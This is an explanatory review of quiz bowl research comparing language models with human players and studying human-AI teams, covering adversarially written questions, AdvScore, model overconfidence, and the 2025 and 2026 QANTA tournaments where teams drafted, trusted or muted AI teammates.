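For *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), experienced quiz writers and editors produced 243 new tossups. As they worked, they saw what GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, would guess after each sentence and how confident it was. They tried to keep its guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence while making sure people could answer by the end. One question, whose answer is the haka, mentions a protest march in New Zealand in November 2024.

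GPT-4o did far worse on these questions than on the old ones:

| Share of the clues revealed | GPT-4o's accuracy | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 22.7% | 23.6% |
| 60% | 32.1% | 30.6% |
| 80% | 42.9% | 40.4% |
| 100% | 53.8% | 52.2% |

On CAIMIRA's items, many of which contain only part of a question, GPT-4o had averaged 96.2%. The drop can't be attributed entirely to the questions being new, because their writers also designed them to fool a language model. A set of new questions written without that aim would separate the two explanations.

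Sung and colleagues also asked fifteen players to guess after every clue on 35 to 40 of the questions. The best models were more accurate than all but the strongest quarter of the players for most of each question. The players were better at judging when they were right. On most questions, players with the correct answer were confident enough to buzz more than half the time, while the models did so less than 45% of the time. The models were also more likely than most players to buzz with a wrong answer.

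The new questions were then used in live matches in 2024 at MIT, at Berkeley and online, with 17 human teams. The standings in QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition* give these totals for the language models against human teams:

| Model | Wins | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 18 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 20 |

GPT-4o usually won, even on questions designed to be hard for language models. But one online human team won nine of its ten matches, three of them against computers. When Sung and colleagues ranked teams by how often they buzzed correctly, the top quarter of human teams did better than any of the models.

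### Where newer questions still caused trouble

The mistakes in the 2024 matches resemble the pattern CAIMIRA found. The models did best when a clue contained a name, even an obscure one, closely tied to the answer. For example, they did well on a question about Brooklyn that mentioned the neighbourhood of Midwood, and on one about telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, that mentioned the protein TRF2. They did badly on a question that described Maurice Ravel's music without giving titles and on one that described Jewish birth ceremonies. These questions were new, so the models' trouble with indirect description was not limited to the Protobowl data.

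Sung, Gor and colleagues tried to measure such gaps between people and AI more systematically in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024). They started with 399 questions from a spring 2023 writing competition in which writers could see the answers of several small AI systems. After editing and complaints from players about unclear questions, 182 remained. Eight teams of trivia experts answered them in live matches, and 165 online workers gave more answers.

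The researchers then used a version of item response theory with one skill for each person or AI system. For each question they estimated how likely an above-average human participant and an above-average AI system were to answer correctly, and called the difference the margin. Their overall measure, AdvScore, is

AdvScore = margin × (1 + discriminability) / (1 + disagreement).

Discriminability is how well a question separates stronger from weaker answerers. Disagreement is how much the expert players' estimated chances of answering correctly differ, which may mean the question is ambiguous. The new set had an average margin of 0.17, so above-average people were 17 percentage points more likely to be right than above-average AI systems. With discriminability of 0.93 and disagreement of 0.08, its AdvScore was 0.31.

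AI systems did better than people on two older sets of questions, which therefore had negative margins. One of them, Bamboogle, asks questions that require combining two facts, such as the capital of the second-largest US state by area. By 2022, it was no longer harder for AI than for people. A set from 2019 was still harder for AI in 2024, but by much less than in 2020. The new set's margin had shrunk the least, but that set had also had the least time to become outdated, and GPT-4o was not among the AI systems tested on it. "Above-average" AI here also means an average over several systems, so the gap between people and the best system may have been smaller than the margin.

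Sung, Gor and colleagues found that questions needing everyday knowledge were especially hard for AI. One such question was which play you get if you take four away from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. Barnard and Smith are two of the Seven Sisters, a group of American colleges, so taking away four gives Chekhov's *Three Sisters*.

Results from newer models are less clear-cut. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports that on newly written bonuses, human teams initially got 42.8% right, while their AI teammates, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 59.4%. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes the top-scoring entry in a 2026 quiz bowl challenge for computers, in which some questions included pictures. For tossups, the entry used GPT-4.1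 mini, a small model, at a total cost of 14 cents. It buzzed on 94.2% of the questions and was right on 72.5% of those, or about 68% of the total.

This system was supposed to buzz only when the model's confidence in its answer was at least 90%, so it was still considerably overconfident. During development, Das and Provath found that it often buzzed too early on vague clues or isolated numbers and confused closely related answers, so they added instructions to limit these mistakes. Because the challenge rewarded cheap systems, its results are a poor guide to how well the strongest models of 2026 could do on the same questions.

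### Do people reason while AI recalls?

The 2024 study's definition of abductive recall includes both reasoning and recall, so it doesn't support a simple split in which people are better at reasoning and AI at recall. For example, a player who understands the description of Ramona Quimby but has never read the books can't name her. Large language models also did well on history questions that, according to the study, required connecting several pieces of information.

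Some questions in the hardest abduction group need little inference. One mentions Mrs. Whatsit, Mrs. Who and Mrs. Which, and anyone who remembers these characters can name *A Wrinkle in Time*. In another, the answer is a rectangle, and one clue is that the uniform probability distribution has this shape. The clues in this group may be hard partly because they concern minor details that appear in few texts.

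A study of Japanese quizzes offers some support for this explanation. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with users of a quiz app on 3,968 questions. Given only the first quarter of each question, GPT-4o answered 47.0% correctly when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 26.3% when it did not. People scored about the same on both groups, 41.9% and 40.5%. A model trained on less text about a subject may do worse on it, however well it can reason. The comparison with people is rough, though, because the app's users could choose when to buzz and their skill is unknown.

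Models can also fail to retrieve something they have learned. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), researchers gave language models the first token of the correct answer, usually a word or part of one. On one set of trivia questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 90.9% to 94.9% and the smaller 8B version from 77.0% to 89.2%. On a harder set, the 70B model's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 70.0%. Some of the gain may come from the token ruling out wrong answers rather than helping the model recall the right one. Even so, a wrong answer alone doesn't show that a model reasoned badly.

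Other errors look more like failures to work out what answer a question calls for. In the 2024 matches, a clue described Alice Walker's trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston, and GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston". It answered "Russia" instead of "Vladimir Putin" when asked for the president of the country represented by the second letter of BRICS. On the Japanese quiz, GPT-4o often answered "torch" instead of "lantern" when asked for a portable light whose name comes from the Greek word for a torch. In each case the model gave something closely connected to the answer. CAIMIRA can't distinguish these errors from gaps in knowledge, because it records only whether an answer was right. The 2024 results also don't show how the language models would have done if allowed to reason in writing first.

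## Human–AI teams in the 2025 and 2026 quiz tournaments

In their 2024 study, Gor and colleagues compared people with AI systems but did not pair them. Their accuracy figures give a rough estimate of what a team could gain by dividing up the questions. If the 15-person team answered the hardest group of abduction questions and the AI answered the rest, accuracy on that group would be 9 percentage points higher than with GPT-4o alone and about 36 points higher than with GPT-4 Turbo alone. Because the group contains only about 9% of the questions, overall accuracy would rise by 0.8 points for GPT-4o and 3.3 points for GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing the 15-person team with a single player would eliminate the gain over GPT-4o, because the two tied on this group.

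Choosing between the partners on each question could gain more. If the 15-person team and GPT-4o made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 96.5% of the hardest group of questions. Always picking a correct partner on those questions would raise GPT-4o's overall score by about 1.9 points. But someone has to choose without knowing the answer, and the published version of CAIMIRA can't do this in a live match because the text it analyses includes the correct answer.

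### Drafting and muting AI teammates

Four *Jeopardy!* champions beat QANTA 190–160 in May 2019, according to Carroll's *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (2026). Boyd-Graber told Carroll that computers are now more accurate than even good human players. Since the 2019 match, his group has moved from having people play against computers to having people play with them. In Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*, he says he wants to build systems that work effectively with people, not just replace them. He thinks the main challenge is getting the computer to give people the information most valuable to them.

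The group held an in-person tournament on 14 June 2025 and an online one a week later. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor and colleagues analyse the 24 games, in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. Each team had up to three people and two AI teammates.

Entrants in a four-week open competition had built the AI teammates, using models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Some teammates sent a single prompt to one model, while others used up to four steps to propose, check and score an answer. The paper reports 16 AI agents, eight for tossups and eight for bonuses, but the organisers combined them in pairs, so there were probably only eight teammates.

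Teams drafted their AI teammates, with the lowest-scoring team choosing first. Teams knew the systems only by nicknames such as RodeRunner and Magicarp, so they had to judge the systems by how they played. The systems that teams drafted early tended to score more points. The rank correlation was 0.76 in person and 0.57 online, although with only eight systems the online figure was not statistically significant.

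On tossups, people and AI teammates could buzz. A wrong buzz barred the whole team from answering, so teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. After a clue about a large-headed man with a multicoloured top hat, one system buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its teammates immediately asked to mute it.

People were wrong on 20.0% of their buzzes and AI systems on 29.4%. Under quiz bowl's scoring rules, the average human buzz therefore earned about 7.0 points and the average AI buzz about 5.6. An average AI teammate was worth keeping unless a person would often have answered in its place. Muting an AI teammate makes more sense when it is unusually weak or the topic doesn't suit it, and teams did mute more in rounds on music and spatial reasoning.

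Gor and colleagues estimated how each team would have scored on tossups if it had never muted anyone. Eight of the nine teams did better by muting, and teams captured 79% of the gain they could have made if they had known in advance how every question would go. The exception was a strong team that muted too readily. The estimates leave out the bonuses that a tossup win brings, and they can't show whether a person would have answered correctly if an AI teammate had not buzzed first with a wrong answer.

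Teams muted at the best moment in only 9% of cases. They muted too late in 73% and too early in 18%, and the early mutes came an average of 9.8 questions too soon. The paper's overall average of 3.4 questions too early is incompatible with these figures, because the early mutes would make the average only 1.8 questions too early even if all the other decisions had been perfectly timed.

### What the teams gained on bonuses

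The question writers tried to exploit the weaknesses of both people and AI systems. They expected people to struggle with precise facts and links between distant subjects, and AI systems to struggle with cultural knowledge and indirect references, as in the 2024 study. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes a question about Clara Schumann's music that AI systems confidently answered with "Franz Liszt" or "Frederic Chopin", while people often waited for more clues.

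Even so, the bonuses favoured AI. The AI systems' average accuracy was more than 20 percentage points above people's on 45% of the bonus parts, while people led by that much on only 11%. Another 18% were hard for both, and the rest were fairly balanced.

For each bonus part, the people on a team first agreed on a guess without AI help. They then saw each AI teammate's answer, confidence and explanation before giving the final answer, the only one that scored. One part asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The people guessed nitrogen. RodeRunner suggested carbon with 93% confidence, and Magicarp suggested nitrogen with 87%. The team kept nitrogen, which was correct.

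The results cover 1,440 answers to 420 different bonus parts. The figures below come from the paper's results table because some figures in its text differ.

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| People's first guess | 42.6% |
| One of the team's two AI teammates, picked at random | 59.2% |
| At least one of the two AI teammates | 77.5% |
| At least one of the people's guess and the two AI answers | 80.5% |
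| Team's final answer | 81.4% |

The final answers were 22.2 points better than those of a randomly chosen AI teammate. In the table, a random choice was right on 59.2% of the parts and at least one AI teammate was right on 77.5%, so both were right on 40.9% and exactly one on 36.6%. Always choosing the right teammate when only one was right would add 18.3 points to the random choice's score, which could account for about four-fifths of the gain.

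On only 3.0% of the parts, people had the right answer when both AI teammates were wrong. The remaining 0.9 points came from final answers that nobody had proposed at first and that teams reached in discussion. Gor and colleagues mention that people often revised their answers using something from the AI output, so an explanation may sometimes have contained a useful fact even when the AI teammate's answer was wrong.

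People's knowledge contributed more than those 3.0 points, because it also helped them choose between the AI answers. When they didn't know the answer and their AI teammates disagreed, they picked the right AI answer 83.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The players' first guesses may understate what they knew, because those guesses earned no points and the players knew that help was coming. They might have thought harder if they had been playing alone. On about half the parts, they had no answer or were not confident in the one they gave.

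A random AI teammate is also an easy standard to beat. Gor and colleagues say that individual AI agents answered 30% to 80% of their questions correctly, so the strongest agent might have scored nearly as well alone as the teams did with two AI teammates. Most teams could not have used it, since the draft usually let only one team have each system. But outside a tournament, anyone could choose the best system, and the gain from adding people might then be only a point or two.

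### When teams trusted the wrong answer

Gor and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, dropping a correct answer for a wrong AI answer, from under-reliance, failing to adopt a correct AI answer when one's own is wrong. Their results table lists over-reliance at 1.5% and under-reliance at 3.7%, but other figures in the paper suggest that under-reliance was higher. In the same table, people adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, so they failed to do so 5.6% of the time. The counts in one chart imply that they missed 36 of 514 opportunities (7.0%) and over-relied on the AI in nine of 641 cases (1.4%).

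People rarely over-relied on AI, partly because they seldom had the chance. When their first guess was right, at least one AI teammate was also right about 93% of the time. The paper also reports that people rejected 88% of misleading AI answers.

The measure also misses some cases of over-reliance. On a bonus whose answer was Luxembourg City, QANTA reports that teams had discussed Luxembourg but moved towards AI suggestions of Bonn and Brussels. If one player has the right answer but the team's first guess is something else, Gor and colleagues count the people as wrong, so an AI suggestion that then draws the team further away does not count as over-reliance.

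People were most likely to keep a wrong answer when one AI teammate supported it and the other had the right one. They failed to switch in about 60% of these cases. The paper gives both 57.6% and 60.7%, and the chart implies 72% (18 of 25). With so few cases, the exact rate is uncertain, but it is far above the overall rate. In the chart, these cases account for half of all under-reliance errors.

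In public, Boyd-Graber has put more emphasis on people trusting AI too much. According to Carroll, he said the worst case was when people had the right answer but deferred to a wrong AI teammate. "AI is banking on trust that it hasn't earned," he said. Deferring to a wrong AI may well be the worse mistake, but it was less common in these games. Maryland Today reports that the researchers had expected people to rely on AI too much and were surprised by how often skilled players trusted their own knowledge and were right.

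The AI teammates' stated confidence was little help. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why people chose an answer when they revised their first guess:

| Reason for the choice | Share of revisions | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI teammates agreed | 54.8% | 100.0% |
| People's own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
| AI explanation | 4.4% | 85.7% |
| AI confidence | 2.2% | 52.3% |
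| AI teammate's reputation | 2.0% | 69.2% |
| Random choice | 1.5% | 31.2% |

The last four rows cover few decisions, so their accuracy figures are rough. The 100% figure for agreement does not hold in general, because the paper also discusses cases in which both AI teammates agreed on a wrong answer.

Confidence scores are hard to compare when different people built the systems. One system's 90% may mean the same as another's 70%, so a player learns little from the scores about which answer is better. Gor and colleagues recommend putting the scores on a common scale, especially when the systems disagree.

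Explanations were more useful when they pointed to specific clues in the question. People abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when they saw such explanations. In one online game, Magicarp gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, while another system gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players correctly switched to the less confident system's answer because its explanation cited the question.

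But people also responded to superficial features. The researchers tested which of 57 features of the explanations predicted a correct answer and which predicted people's choices. GPT-4o rated how well each explanation reflected the meaning of the question, and this rating predicted with 76% accuracy whether the answer was right. The presence of quotation marks predicted with 70% accuracy which explanation people would choose, but was a much weaker predictor of correctness. The findings about people's choices come from only 90 cases, compared with 3,720 AI answers for the findings about correctness. The researchers did not vary the explanations experimentally, so the better ones may have accompanied easier questions.

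Teams seemed to improve with practice. When their AI teammates disagreed, their rate of finding the right answer rose from 27.1% to 87.5% over the rounds. However, some of the improvement could have come from differences in the questions, since each round had its own theme, and from the playoffs eliminating weaker teams.

### A test beyond trivia

Quiz bowl experts answering questions designed for teamwork are a favourable case for human–AI teams. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader set of 1,886 items, including science questions, fact-checking, questions about long documents, and conversations in which the task was to detect deception. More than 420 people recruited online took part, and the AI system was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

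On the 952 items in the main test, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and GPT-5-mini's answer was right 68.9% of the time. The researchers then used the confidence of both to decide whose answer to accept. The best version of this method was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 points more than GPT-5-mini alone, or about four items. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small effect, so its results don't establish whether the gain was real.

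People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on 8.9% of the items, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78%. That share is larger than the 3.0% on which quiz players alone had the right answer, but Xu and colleagues had no good way to tell when to trust people over GPT-5-mini. The model was often just as confident when it was wrong, and on the deception tasks its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

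The quiz teams' much larger gain over a random AI teammate doesn't contradict this result. Most of that gain came from choosing between two different AI systems, and Xu and colleagues used only one. The quiz teams could also discuss the answers and use expert knowledge to judge them, while the online participants were not specialists and the routing rules used only confidence.

Xu and colleagues also gave people help on the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the 37.7% that GPT-5-mini scored alone. When its main answer was right, the help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points. When that answer was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Participants tended to favor the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The novices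 in the 2018 quiz experiment had similar trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones.

Breaking questions into smaller tasks avoided some of this, because people worked on the parts where GPT-5-mini was unsure. The method helped with questions about long documents but not with detecting deception. GPT-5-mini created tasks about a conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

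### Adding pictures in 2026

For the next tournament, on 27 and 28 June 2026, the organisers added pictures to the questions. According to QANTA's announcement, clues could include photographs, artworks, maps and scientific diagrams. QANTA asked writers for questions that expert humans could solve by combining image and text but that would be hard for AI. In its announcement *QANTA 2026*, TRAILS, a research institute that co-sponsored the event, invited high school and university students to play at Maryland or online. People could again work with AI teammates, with a human captain giving the final answer on bonuses.

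A separate contest ranked the computer entries, and its organisers planned a workshop on them at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in Seoul that July. In the entry that Das and Provath describe, GPT-4.1 handled the bonuses, getting 89.1% of the parts right and every part right on 72.7% of the questions. According to the manual on QANTA's leaderboard, a simulated player, the small language model GPT-4o mini, is used to measure how often an entry's recommendations are accepted. Das and Provath report a rate of 33.8% for their entry, but attribute it to human participants. The simulated player's accuracy rose by 16.4 points with the entry's help.

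The simulated player judged advice poorly. One entry, whose name suggests a small Llama model, got only 53.6% of the parts right, yet the player adopted its answers 47.8% of the time, and the player's accuracy fell by 14 points. It adopted Das and Provath's much better answers less often, perhaps because it had already reached many of them. The 2025 teams could use earlier questions to learn which AI teammates to ignore, but the manual describes no such step for the simulated player.
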